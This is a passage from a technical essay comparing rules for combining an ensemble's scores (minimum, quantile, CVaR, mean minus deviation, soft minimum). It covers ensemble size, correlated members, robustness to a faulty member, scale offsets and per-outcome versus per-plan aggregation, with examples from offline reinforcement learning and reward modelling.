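| Power-law tail of low scores | 1.67 | 5.53 | 10.68 |

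With an exponential tail, the gap grows like ln N instead of √(2 ln N). In the power-law case, the chance of a score more than x below the top falls as 1/x³, and the gap roughly doubles each time N increases eightfold. With ten members, this case is hard to distinguish from the normal one, so a developer who tunes a ten-member minimum and then scales up could find it much more cautious than expected.

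When scores have a lower bound, the minimum can't fall below it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* that as the number of independent draws grows, their minimum converges to the lowest value the distribution allows. If the scores are probabilities, that value is at least zero. If the members are rival definitions of harm, the minimum stops falling once every definition is included.

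CVaR's gap is bounded for every distribution with a finite standard deviation. The adversary behind CVaR can raise no member's weight by more than a factor of 1/α, which limits the chi-square divergence from the original credences to (1 − α)/α. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for mean minus deviation then shows that the gap is at most σ√((1 − α)/α), or 3σ at α = 0.1. The quantile is never lower than CVaR, so its gap has the same bound. The soft minimum has no such bound, and its gap grows without limit for any positive t when the low scores have a power-law tail.

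### Correlated members

Members trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. If any two members' scores have correlation ρ, each score is the true mean plus a shared error with variance ρσ² and an individual error with variance (1 − ρ)σ². *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) uses the same split to bound the maximum of correlated normal variables.

The shared error is the same for every member, and all the rules satisfy the shift axiom, so the combined score contains that error in full. If all members overrate an action by 4 points, the result is 4 points too high under the minimum, under CVaR at any α and under mean minus deviation with any λ.

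Only the individual errors produce a gap, and their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). The gaps of the minimum, the quantile, CVaR and mean minus deviation are therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The factor is 1 − ρ for the variance rule and for the soft minimum's limit under normal scores, because these depend on the variance.

At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.32, so the minimum over 500 members lies 0.96σ below the mean, a smaller gap than four independent members would give. The shared error has a standard deviation of 0.95σ, which is enough to cancel that gap in about one action in six. An optimizer seeking high scores will tend to find those actions.

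Reducing the correlation between members is often a more efficient way to increase caution than adding members. Lowering the correlation ρ from 0.9 to 0.82 widens the gap by 35 percent, as much as going from 50 members to 500.

### Five hundred value networks

An and colleagues encountered this trade-off in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and can't try new ones. The agent relies on value networks, neural networks that estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. Their estimates can be far too high for actions that the recordings don't cover, and the agent can't check them. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), takes the lower of two value networks' estimates. An and colleagues extended it to take the lowest of N estimates and called the result SAC-N.

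On 18 datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, the best earlier method, and 16.2 for plain SAC. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. As the normal model predicts, the penalty was larger for random actions than for recorded ones, and the difference increased with N.

An and colleagues needed very different numbers of networks for different robots. Ten were enough for one robot, and 20 for most datasets of another. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, they used 500 on three datasets and 200 on the other three. On the medium-quality hopper data, 2 networks scored 0.8, 50 scored 7.3 and 500 scored 100.3. Under the normal model, going from 50 to 500 networks widens the gap between the mean and the minimum by only a third, so there seems to be a threshold below which the agent keeps choosing overestimated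 actions and above which the penalty outweighs the overestimates.

An and colleagues traced the problem to the networks' gradients, which show how each estimate changes as the action changes. Near a recorded action, the networks' estimates are similar. If their gradients also point the same way, the estimates stay similar after a small step away from the data, and the minimum hardly penalizes that step. For a step of length k in direction w, the variance of the estimates is roughly k² times the variance of the gradients along w.

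Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a training penalty for pairs of networks whose gradients align. It averaged 85.2 with 50 networks on the hopper datasets, where SAC-N had needed 500, and ten on all the others. EDAC also cut training time per thousand steps from 44 seconds to 31 and memory from 5.1 gigabytes to 1.8. With 50 networks on the medium-quality hopper data, the diversity penalty raised the score from 7.3 to 101.6. But on hopper data recorded from a random policy, a penalty of the same strength lowered the score of 50 networks from 25.3 to 6.7.

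The networks have to disagree more about unfamiliar actions than about recorded ones. An and colleagues also tried rewarding the networks directly for giving different values to recorded actions. On one walking dataset, this gave raw returns of at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the networks' estimates had a standard deviation of 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones. Under EDAC the figures were 1.2 and 10.5, so taking the minimum penalized unfamiliar actions but barely lowered the values of recorded ones.

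Adding members does not help every method. CQL already lowers its estimates for actions outside the data. When An and colleagues increased its value networks from two to a hundred, its score on the medium-quality hopper data fell from 61.9 to 43.7.

### Random subsets

In online reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps collecting new data, taking the minimum causes problems at much smaller ensemble sizes. Chen and colleagues found that on a simulated four-legged robot, taking the minimum over more than three value networks led to severe underestimates and unstable training. Each network learns from targets that include the ensemble's own estimate for the next step, so an underestimate at one step carries over to the step before. An online agent can discover that an overrated action is bad by trying it, but it may never try an underrated one. This probably explains why SAC-N could use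 500 networks when more than three were too many here.

REDQ trains N networks but takes the minimum over only M of them, drawn at random for each update. The defaults are N = 10 and M = 2. If the networks' errors are independent and identically distributed, every subset of M networks has the same expected minimum, so the expected bias depends on M and not on N. With M = 2 and normally distributed scores for a single action, the expected minimum is 0.56σ below the mean whether the ensemble has ten members or a thousand. The agent also picks the action with the highest estimate, which pushes estimates up, and with M = 2 the two effects nearly cancel. Larger values of M push the bias further down.

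Increasing N then serves a separate purpose, which is to reduce noise. Averaging the result over all possible subsets makes its variance fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. For pairs drawn from ten networks, this average is a weighted sum of the ranked scores, with weights of 0.2 on the lowest, 0.178 on the next and so on down to zero on the highest. These weights never increase from worst to best, so they meet Acerbi's conditions for a coherent rule. In the experiments, though, the averaged version did much worse than random draws on the four-legged robot and about as well on three others. Chen and colleagues suggest that the randomness may reduce overfitting or help exploration.

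*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) builds on REDQ for teams of agents and likewise notes that enlarging the subset turns overestimation into underestimation.

### Recent results on ensemble size

A fixed number of lowest members is not a fixed level of caution. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, train an agent on an ensemble of N models of its environment and use a weighted average of the k lowest values, with more weight on lower ones. They prove that with k fixed, the expected value can't rise as N grows. Their results on three robots fit this:

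| N | k | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 118.1 | 114.7 | 112.2 |
| 12 | 5 | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |

A rule that averages the five lowest values uses the whole ensemble when it has five members, but only the bottom 42 percent when it has twelve. With equal weights and independent normal values, the gap between the ensemble mean and this average would grow from zero to 0.88σ. The scores fell by seven to ten points, so the extra caution did harm on these datasets. To add models without adding caution, one has to raise k, the number of values averaged, in proportion to the ensemble size N.

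*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces SAC-N's minimum with the worst case over an ellipsoid around the networks' estimates. If the ellipsoid must cover every estimate, each new outlier stretches it, much as it would lower the minimum. If it must cover only 90 percent of them, its size settles as networks are added. On the smallest dataset for the RiverSwim test problem, SAC-N scored 47, the full ellipsoid 55 and the 90 percent version 60. With ten times as much data, the three scores were within two points of each other.

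A few members seem to be enough for rules whose caution settles as members are added. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a lower confidence bound, which is a mean minus a penalty for spread. Its performance improved with the first few value networks and then levelled off, though the test covered only two environments.

Mean minus deviation stays equally cautious as members are added only if the formula for the deviation is correct. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) uses ten value networks and, on most tasks, a coefficient of 0.5. Its printed formula divides the square root of the summed squared deviations by N, which gives σ/√N instead of the standard deviation σ. This may be only a misprint, but if the code does the same, the penalty with ten networks is 0.16σ instead of 0.5σ, and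 it shrinks towards zero as more networks are added.

An algorithm can use both kinds of rule. In *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) subtract a multiple of σ when they train the value networks, but they train the policy on the minimum over the same networks. Adding networks therefore makes only the policy's objective more cautious.

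### Copies and new members

Adding an exact copy of a member brings no new information, and the minimum ignores it. The other rules give each member a credence of 1/N, so a copy doubles the votes for one opinion. Take plan B again, which nine members score at 8 and one at −10:

| Rule | Original ten | Copy of the dissenter added | Copy of an approving member added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
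| Minimum | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Quantile, α = 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −1 | −8.4 | −0.2 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.8 | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| Soft minimum, t = 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

Adding one copy of the dissenter doesn't change the quantile, but adding a second raises the dissenters' share to a quarter and lowers the quantile from 8 to −10.

Adding copies of a member doesn't change the result if the original and its copies split its credence, because all these rules depend only on how much credence each score carries. Splitting credence is easy for exact copies but harder for two wordings of nearly the same definition of harm, or for two reward models that differ only in their seeds, since someone has to judge how far they count as one member.

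Adding a member whose scores differ from the others' can raise or lower the combined score under most rules, but it can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If the members are interchangeable, an eleventh sets a new minimum for one action in eleven. When it does, the minimum falls by about half a standard deviation if the scores are independent and normal. The minimum falls whether the new member's low score reflects a real danger or a mistake, so good actions become more likely to fail a fixed threshold.

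## What can one wrong member do to the result?

How much harm one wrong member can do depends on the rule and on whether its score is too low or too high. For example, a score that is too low can rule out a good action under the minimum, and one that is too high can get a bad action chosen under the mean.

### Five members that agree

Suppose five members with equal credence all score an action at c, and then a fault lowers one member's score by d. The minimum falls by d. The mean falls by 0.2d, because the faulty member holds a fifth of the credence. CVaR at α = 0.4 averages the lowest two scores, c − d and c, so it falls by d/2. The quantile at 0.4 is the second-lowest score, which is still c.

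For mean minus deviation, the faulty score lies 0.8d below the new mean and the other four lie 0.2d above it. The variance is

(0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) × d² / 5 = 0.16d²

so σ is 0.4d, and the mean minus one standard deviation falls by 0.2d + 0.4d = 0.6d.

If the fault instead raises the score by d, the lowest two scores are both still c, so the minimum, the quantile and CVaR don't change. The mean rises by 0.2d. The standard deviation is again 0.4d, since it depends only on the distances between the scores, so the mean minus one standard deviation falls by 0.2d. With five members, a drop occurs at any λ above 0.5, the limit for monotonicity.

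When one score falls by d, the soft minimum changes by −(1/t) × ln(0.8 + 0.2 × exp(td)). If d is small, this is about −0.2d, the same as for the mean. If d is large, it is about −d + (ln 5)/t, so the soft minimum falls by a fixed amount less than the minimum does (1.6 points less at t = 1).

| Rule | One score falls by d | One score rises by d |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2d | +0.2d |
| Minimum | −d | 0 |
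| Quantile, α = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | −0.5d | 0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.6d | −0.2d |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.2d − 0.08d² | +0.2d − 0.08d² |
| Soft minimum, t = 1, large d | −d + 1.6 | +0.2 |

Adding members dilutes the error under most of these rules. With fifty members, one score that is d below the others lowers the mean by 0.02d, CVaR at level 0.4 by 0.05d, and the mean minus one standard deviation by 0.16d. The minimum still falls by the full d, and the soft minimum at t = 1 falls by d − 3.9 points.

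The zeros in the last column depend on the members agreeing before the fault. In plan B, nine members score 8 and one scores −10. If a fault raises the −10 to 8, the minimum rises from −10 to 8 and the only warning is lost. The minimum can't go above 8, because the other nine members still score 8.

### How many errors it takes

Statisticians measure resistance to bad data with the breakdown point, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation. In its simplest form, it is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced to push the result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather count both directions together, but the table separates them because overrating an action and underrating it do different kinds of harm. The table gives each breakdown point as a number of members out of five.

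| Rule | Members needed to push the result down without limit | Members needed to push it up without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 |
| Quantile, α = 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Soft minimum | 1 | 5 |

For mean minus deviation, the last column depends on λ. If a share p of the members move up together by d, the result changes by pd − λd√(p(1 − p)). It therefore rises only when p is above λ²/(1 + λ²), which is more than half the members at λ = 1. A single member can lower the result with either a very low score or a very high one.

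If the quantile is the kth lowest of N scores, it takes k low errors to drag it down and N − k + 1 high errors to push it up. These always add up to N + 1, so a quantile that tolerates one more false alarm tolerates one fewer false approval. Davies and Gather prove more generally that, for large samples, no rule that satisfies the shift axiom can have a breakdown point above one half. The median reaches that limit. The limit exists because, when half the scores lie near c and half lie far away, nothing in the scores indicates which half moved.

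Davies and Gather note that prior knowledge of the possible range removes the limit. A developer who knows that no score from a working member can be below −2 can raise every lower score to −2. For plan B, this raises CVaR at 0.2 from −1 to 3. It helps the minimum less, since one faulty member can still lower every action's minimum to −2.

The table also shows why people disagree so strongly about the minimum. If at least one member doesn't overrate an action, the minimum doesn't overrate it either, because it is never higher than that member's score. This holds however wrong the other members are. The developer doesn't need to know which member is sound, and it can be a different one for each action.

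If the objective is the minimum and one member scores every action far below the others, only that member's scores count, and the developer is back to optimizing a single model with all its exploitable errors. If the member has failed and returns −100 for everything, every action ties, and a requirement that the minimum be at least zero would reject them all.

### Small credence, extreme score

Statisticians use the influence function to measure how fast the damage grows, which breakdown points don't show. It is the change in the result from adding a member with score z and a tiny credence ε, divided by ε. The next table gives its values, in units of σ, for a very large ensemble with normally distributed scores, with α = 0.1, λ = 1 and t = 1/σ.

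| Rule | New member 3σ below the mean | 6σ below | 6σ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3 | −6 | +6 |
| Quantile | −5.1 | −5.1 | +0.6 |
| CVaR | −16.7 | −46.7 | +0.5 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −7 | −23.5 | −11.5 |
| Soft minimum | −11.2 | −244 | +1.0 |

A new score's effect on the quantile depends only on whether the score falls above or below it. For CVaR, the effect of a low score grows linearly as the score falls, with slope 1/α. For mean minus deviation, it grows with the square of the score's distance from the mean, and for the soft minimum it grows exponentially. A new lowest score moves the minimum all the way to that score, however small its credence, so the effect per unit of credence has no finite value.

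These rates hold only while ε is tiny. In a real ensemble of five, one bad score makes up most of the spread, so the square and the exponential both become linear, as in the five-member calculation. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless warn that one low score can dominate the soft minimum when t is large, and suggest quantile-based rules such as CVaR for heavy-tailed scores.

### Coherence against robustness

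CVaR's linear response to a single extreme value is central to a long argument in finance. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) started from 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio. At the 99 percent level, the quantile and CVaR were close, at $8.887 million and $9.291 million. They then added one scenario and varied its size. Once the added loss was large, increasing it further barely changed the quantile but kept raising CVaR.

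Their general result concerns rules that take a weighted average of the ranked scores. They call such a rule robust if a small change in the distribution of scores causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, whatever the sample size. Their measure of distance depends on how much probability moves but hardly on how far, so moving one percent of the scores any distance counts as a small change. A rule is robust in this sense only if it gives no weight to the most extreme ranks at either end. By Acerbi's theorem, a coherent rule's weights never increase from the worst score to the best. If such a rule gave the worst scores no weight, all its other weights would be zero too, which is impossible because the weights add up to 1. So no rule in this family is both coherent and robust. The plain mean is not robust in this sense either, which suggests that the definition is very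 strict.

As a compromise, Cont and colleagues propose dropping the lowest scores and averaging the next ones. With ten members, this could mean discarding the lowest score and averaging the second and third lowest. The result can then fall without limit only if at least two members are wrong. This trimmed rule breaks the addition axiom, but that matters little for ensembles. A bigger drawback is that it discards the −10 in plan B and returns 8, just as the quantile does.

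The trim has to remove at least one whole member to limit the effect of a faulty one. With five members, cutting the lowest 0.1 of the credence from CVaR at 0.4 only reduces the weight on the lowest score from 1/2 to 1/3, so one faulty member can still lower the result without limit, though more slowly. Cont and colleagues remark that a trim smaller than one observation is indistinguishable in a sample from ordinary CVaR, which isn't quite right here because the weights differ.

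### Replies in defence of CVaR

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to the test. Two distributions can be very close by its measure of distance and still have completely different tails, so a rule can pass only if it is insensitive to the tail, which is what risk measures in finance are meant to capture. The three researchers also object to sorting rules into robust and non-robust, and propose an index instead. Roughly, the index is 1/p, where p is the smallest power such that the rule stays finite for every distribution with a finite average of |score|^p. CVaR has an index of 1, the highest possible for a convex risk measure. By the same definition, the soft minimum has an index of 0, because it needs exponentially thin tails to stay finite.

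One of their examples repairs mean minus deviation. It measures spread using only the scores below the mean:

mean − a × √( average of max(0, mean − score)² )

with a between 0 and 1. This rule has an index of 1/2 and never falls when a score rises. In the five-member case with a = 1, one low error costs 0.56d, almost as much as before, but one high error now raises the result by 0.02d instead of lowering it by 0.2d.

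The index describes how estimates behave in large samples, so it is of little use to someone with five reward models, one of them broken. The other defence of CVaR fits ensembles better. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, argue that comparing two rules on the same portfolio is the wrong test, because investors choose their portfolios with the rule in mind. Under the quantile, the best choice is to concentrate all the extreme losses in an event just rare enough not to count. If the event is slightly more likely than the model predicts, the losses do count. In their simulated example, the investor's model slightly underestimates a heavy-tailed loss, and the quantile of the portfolio is much higher than planned, while CVaR barely changes.

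The same thing can happen in an ensemble. Suppose ten members, each with a credence of 0.1, score a plan at 8, and an optimizer can repeatedly make a change that raises nine of the scores by 1 and lowers the tenth by 100. The quantile at 0.2 rises with every change. After ten changes, nine members score the plan at 18 and the tenth scores it at −992, and the quantile is 18. If the tenth member's credence should have been 0.2, the correct quantile would be −992. CVaR at 0.2 falls by 49.5 with the first change, so an optimizer using CVaR would not make it.

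This defence is conditional because, according to *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, CVaR also loses its robustness in some settings if the alternative models can assign ever larger losses to ever rarer events. And the argument assumes that the low scores deserve attention. If one member is broken and scores everything low, the optimizer gains nothing by avoiding its low scores.

### A fault or the only correct warning

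Suppose four members score an action at c and one scores it at c − d, and the true value is c if the lone score is a fault and c − d if it is correct. For any rule, the absolute errors in these two cases add up to at least d. The minimum is exact if the lone score is correct and too low by d if it is a fault. The quantile at 0.4 is exact if the lone score is a fault and too high by d if it is correct. CVaR at 0.4 is off by d/2 in either case.

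No rule that receives only these five numbers can do better, because the numbers are the same in both cases. The choice of rule amounts to a guess about how often a lone low score is correct. If it is correct with probability π, the true value averages c − πd. The mean gives this value for π = 0.2, CVaR at 0.4 for π = 0.5 and the minimum for π = 1. A developer who considers overrating an action much worse than underrating it has a reason to use a score below this average. A better estimate of π has to come from information beyond the five scores, such as the member's record on past cases or a person's review of the action.

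When the lone score is high instead, at c + d, the mean minus one standard deviation does worse than any of these compromises. It is too low by 0.2d if the other four members are right and by 1.2d if the lone member is right.

### Members on the wrong scale

Comparing scores across many actions can reveal one possible fault, a member that consistently scores lower than the rest. If ten members are equally strict and equally noisy, each should give the lowest score for about a tenth of the actions. A member that gives the lowest score for 95 percent of actions may be the only strict member, or it may just score on a lower scale.

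Reward models trained on comparisons are prone to this because each member's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a different arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median "meaningless" in that case.

For example, suppose four members give answer X a score of 3 and answer Y a score of 1, while a fifth gives them 2 and 2.5. The minimum is 2 for X and 1 for Y, so X wins. If we subtract 10 from both of the fifth member's scores, it still scores Y 0.5 points above X. But the minimum becomes −8 for X and −7.5 for Y, so Y wins because the fifth member alone now sets both minimums. The mean favors X by 1.5 points in both cases, because the subtracted constant cancels out.

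If one member of a five-member ensemble always gives scores that are far too high, its score is never the minimum, so an objective based on the minimum effectively uses only the other four. Under the mean minus one standard deviation, that member has a permanent weight of about −0.2, so the optimizer is rewarded for answers to which it gives lower scores.

Offsets can also look like uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) trained ten reward models independently, with the same settings and the same roughly 50,000 comparisons, and they gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The spread may come partly from real disagreement about the answer and partly from arbitrary constants, but a single answer's raw scores can't separate the two.

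The formula that Banerjee and Gopalan give for their best policy is sensitive to a constant added to every score. It raises an answer's probability according to the answer's score divided by that score's variance. If two answers have scores of 1 and 2 and variances of 1 and 4, the ratios are 1 and 0.5, which favors the first answer. Subtracting 3 from both scores changes the ratios to −2 and −0.25, which favors the second. The printed formula omits a term that the exact solution includes because the probabilities must add up to 1. That term cancels the constant.

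### Two ways to line the members up

The training penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use to fix these constants is, for a pair of answers with scores a and b,

η × (a + b)²

where η is a small positive number. Adding a constant C to both scores doesn't affect the fit to the comparisons, but it turns the penalty into η × (a + b + 2C)². This is zero when C = −(a + b)/2, and the scores then become (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. Every member now puts its zero halfway between the two answers, so members that agree about the difference also agree about the scores. Reward models that learn from ratings of single answers, such as labels for factual accuracy, don't need the correction.

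The penalty acts only on the training prompts, so the members may diverge again on unfamiliar ones. With the new zero, a negative score means that an answer is worse than the midpoint of a typical training pair, not that it is unacceptable. A developer who wants to treat negative scores as objections has to set the threshold for an unacceptable answer separately. Even with a common zero, Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior to the mean, the median and mean minus deviation.

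Standardization adjusts a member's scores after training by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the average covers many prompts, subtracting it can't remove a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Taking a separate average over several answers to each prompt does remove the constant, but may also remove a real warning. If all the sampled answers are dangerous and a member correctly scores every one at −10, its standardized scores are all zero.

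Dividing by the standard deviation also has drawbacks. A member that scores the available actions almost equally has a tiny standard deviation, so the division enlarges its small differences until they count as much as another member's large ones. One extreme score increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks all the member's other scores.

### Levels and units

Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. According to a standard result in that field, the mean needs comparable units, so that one point from one member is worth as much as one point from another, but it doesn't need a common zero. The minimum needs comparable levels, so that one member's score can meaningfully be called lower than another's, but the gaps between scores don't have to mean anything.

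Suppose two members score action X at 0 and 4, and action Y at 1 and 2. The means are 2 and 1.5, so the mean ranks X higher. If every score is replaced by its square root, the means become 1 and 1.21, and Y ranks higher. The minimum ranks Y higher both times, because taking square roots never changes which score is lower. The quantile has the same advantage. CVaR, mean minus deviation and the soft minimum need both the levels and the units of the scores to be comparable across members, because they compare members with each other and also add up or average distances.

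When ensemble members are trained on comparisons, their score differences share a unit, but their absolute scores aren't comparable. A one-point difference always means that the member predicts people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, although an overconfident member will exaggerate its differences. This is enough for the mean but not for the minimum, which depends on comparing absolute scores across members. A shared grading scale, on which every member places "serious harm" below "minor harm", makes grades comparable across members without fixing the distance between them, so it suits the minimum or a quantile.

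If the members' scores share a unit but not a zero point, a developer can still take the minimum of the score improvements over a reference answer. The developer subtracts each member's score for a fixed reference answer from its score for a new answer to the same prompt, which exactly cancels any constant offset in that member's scores. The minimum of these differences is positive only if every member scores the new answer above the reference. However, the choice of reference can change which answer wins, and if the reference is harmful, a slightly less harmful answer can pass.

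## Should the rule be applied to each outcome or to the whole plan?

A plan can lead to several outcomes, and each ensemble member scores all of them. A developer can apply the aggregation rule to each outcome's scores and then average the results over the outcomes. Or the developer can first average each member's scores over the outcomes and then apply the rule to those averages, one per member. Both orders give the same result when the rule is the mean, but with a cautious rule the order can change which plan scores highest.

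### A plan with two outcomes

Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two equally likely situations. The first member scores the plan at 0 in one situation and 10 in the other, and the second member scores it at 10 and 0. If we apply the minimum to each outcome, we get 0 in both situations, so the plan scores 0. If we average each member's scores first and then take the minimum, both averages are 5, so the plan scores 5.

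The minimum by outcome can never be higher than the minimum by plan. In every outcome, the lowest score is at most the score that any particular member j gives. Averaging both sides over the outcomes gives

average of the lowest scores ≤ member j's average score

This holds for every member, including the one with the lowest average, and that average is the minimum by plan. The two results are equal only if one member gives the lowest score, or ties for it, in every possible outcome.

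The inequality also holds for CVaR, mean minus deviation and the soft minimum, because these rules are concave and each member's score for the plan is the average of its scores for the outcomes. The quantile is not concave, so it can be more cautious when applied to the whole plan than when applied to each outcome. For example, suppose there are ten members and two equally likely outcomes. The first member scores one outcome at −10, the second member scores the other at −10, and all other scores are 8.

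| Rule | By outcome | By plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Minimum | −10 | −1 |
| Quantile, α = 0.2 | 8 | −1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Soft minimum, t = 0.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

The quantile ignores a single dissenter in each outcome, but over the whole plan there are two dissenters and it can ignore only one.

### One right member, or a different one each time

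Taking the minimum for each outcome assumes that a different ensemble member may be right each time, as if an adversary chose the member after seeing the outcome. Taking it once for the whole plan assumes that the same member is right throughout, so the adversary has to choose before the outcome is known.

If the members are rival definitions of harm, the second assumption is natural, since the correct definition doesn't change with the situation. It is less natural for reward models trained from different seeds, because one may be accurate about medical questions and wrong about legal ones, while another has the opposite fault.

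The choice between applying the rule to each outcome and applying it to the whole plan matters most when members' errors vary from one outcome to the next. Suppose ten members score 100 equally likely outcomes, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. Taking the minimum for each outcome and then averaging over outcomes gives a score that is, on average, 1.54σ below the mean. If each member's scores are averaged over the outcomes first, its errors largely cancel, and the minimum is on average only 0.15σ below the mean. If each member instead makes the same error in every outcome, both methods give 1.54σ.

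Applying a cautious rule to each outcome can reject a plan that every member scores higher on average. Suppose the two members from the first example both score a safe alternative at 3. The minimum by outcome is 0 for the risky plan, so the rule selects the safe alternative. But each member's average score for the risky plan over the two situations is 5. If either member is right in both situations, the rule has rejected the better plan.

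### Worst cases per step and per trajectory

For a robot, the outcomes can be the successive steps of a path. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, but forgets that it might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what she wants. Her training maps have no lava, so reward functions that punish lava would have produced the same behaviour there and remain plausible. The robot samples plausible reward functions and plans for the worst of them.

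Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of taking the minimum. One adds up each reward function's score over the whole path and takes the lowest total. The other takes the lowest score at each step and adds those up, which is more conservative because the worst reward function can change from step to step. The second is also easier to plan with, because the lowest score at each step is itself a reward function and standard planning methods apply. The lowest total doesn't split into separate steps, so it needs a different method.

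The per-step version was substantially more reliable in their tests, and they suspect the reason is sampling. Per step, each dangerous terrain needs at least one sampled reward function that punishes it, and this can be a different one for each terrain. Per path, a single reward function has to punish all of them to represent the full worst case. Suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each of 50 sampled reward functions has an independent 10 percent chance of punishing each terrain. There is a 98 percent chance that every terrain has at least one reward function against it, but only a 5 percent chance that one reward function punishes all three. If their explanation is right, the extra caution made up for a small sample, so the result doesn't show that the true reward changes from step to step.

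Both versions need a reference point, just as reward models need a common zero. Giving the starting state a score of zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. In the tests, the best reference was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. Even with that reference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a robot that avoids unfamiliar dangers such as lava will also avoid unfamiliar rewards such as a pot of gold.

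### CVaR over whole policies

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) cite that kind of avoidance as an example of excessive caution. Their method, BROIL, applies the rule to the whole plan. It computes a policy's expected total reward under each sampled reward function, then combines the CVaR of those totals with their mean. Javed and colleagues later did the same for policies trained with policy gradients.

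Brown and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, on average and with later visits discounted. For a fixed reward function, the expected total reward is linear in these frequencies. CVaR, written as a maximum over v, only adds terms of the form max(0, v − total), so optimizing the whole-plan objective becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Unlike many robust planning methods, BROIL does not require the adversary to choose separately in each state.

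In one test by Brown and colleagues, a machine ages through four states, and in each state the policy can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but its chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.01 in the present convention, so CVaR averaged the worst 20. The policy that maximized the mean never replaced anything, while the one that maximized CVaR always replaced parts in the oldest state and replaced them with some probability in the two states before it.

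Randomizing between actions can help only if the rule is applied to the whole plan. If the rule scores each action separately, a random choice between two actions is worth the average of their results, which can't beat the better one. If two ensemble members score one action 0 and 10 and another action 10 and 0, each action has a minimum of 0. An equal mixture of the two averages 5 for each member, so applying the rule to the whole plan gives a minimum of 5. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom allows this kind of hedging.

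BROIL can also subtract a demonstrator's expected total reward from the policy's under each reward function. In a small grid world, a demonstrator had walked only on white cells, and the penalty for red cells was unknown. Without the subtraction, the CVaR policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too. With it, the most cautious policy avoided red cells entirely, because any penalty for white cells would also lower the demonstrator's total.

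### Boxes, hulls and ellipsoids

The same question arises within a single choice of action. SAC-N takes the lowest of N networks' value estimates for each action, and its policy chooses among the actions at random. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this is equivalent to taking the worst case over a box, which contains every combination of action values that lie between each action's lowest and highest estimates. Since probabilities are never negative, the worst combination gives every action its lowest value, even if no single network gives the lowest estimate for all of them.

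Their method, ERSAC, replaces the box with a smaller set, the convex hull, which contains only weighted averages of the networks' complete lists of values. The worst case over the hull is the lowest average value that any one network gives the policy, which is the minimum by plan. For two networks that value two actions at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the box includes (0, 0), but the hull is the line segment between the two lists. A policy that picks each action half the time has a worst-case value of 0 over the box and 5 over the hull.

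An ellipsoid around the mean of the lists gives

average over networks − radius × standard deviation

where each network contributes its policy average. This is mean minus deviation by plan, with the radius as λ. If the values are normally distributed, an ellipsoid that covers 90 percent of them has a radius of about 2.1 with two actions and 2.8 with four. For a policy that always takes the same action, this is about as cautious as the minimum over 100 networks, which averages 2.5σ below the mean. The ellipsoid is gentler when the policy mixes actions on which the networks' errors offset each other.

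Chenreddy and Delage compared the sets on offline problems. They varied the amount of recorded data and whether the policy that produced it sought or avoided risk. On their scale, a random policy gets 0 and a reference policy 100. With the smallest datasets, the averages were:

| Problem | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | 90 percent ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 |
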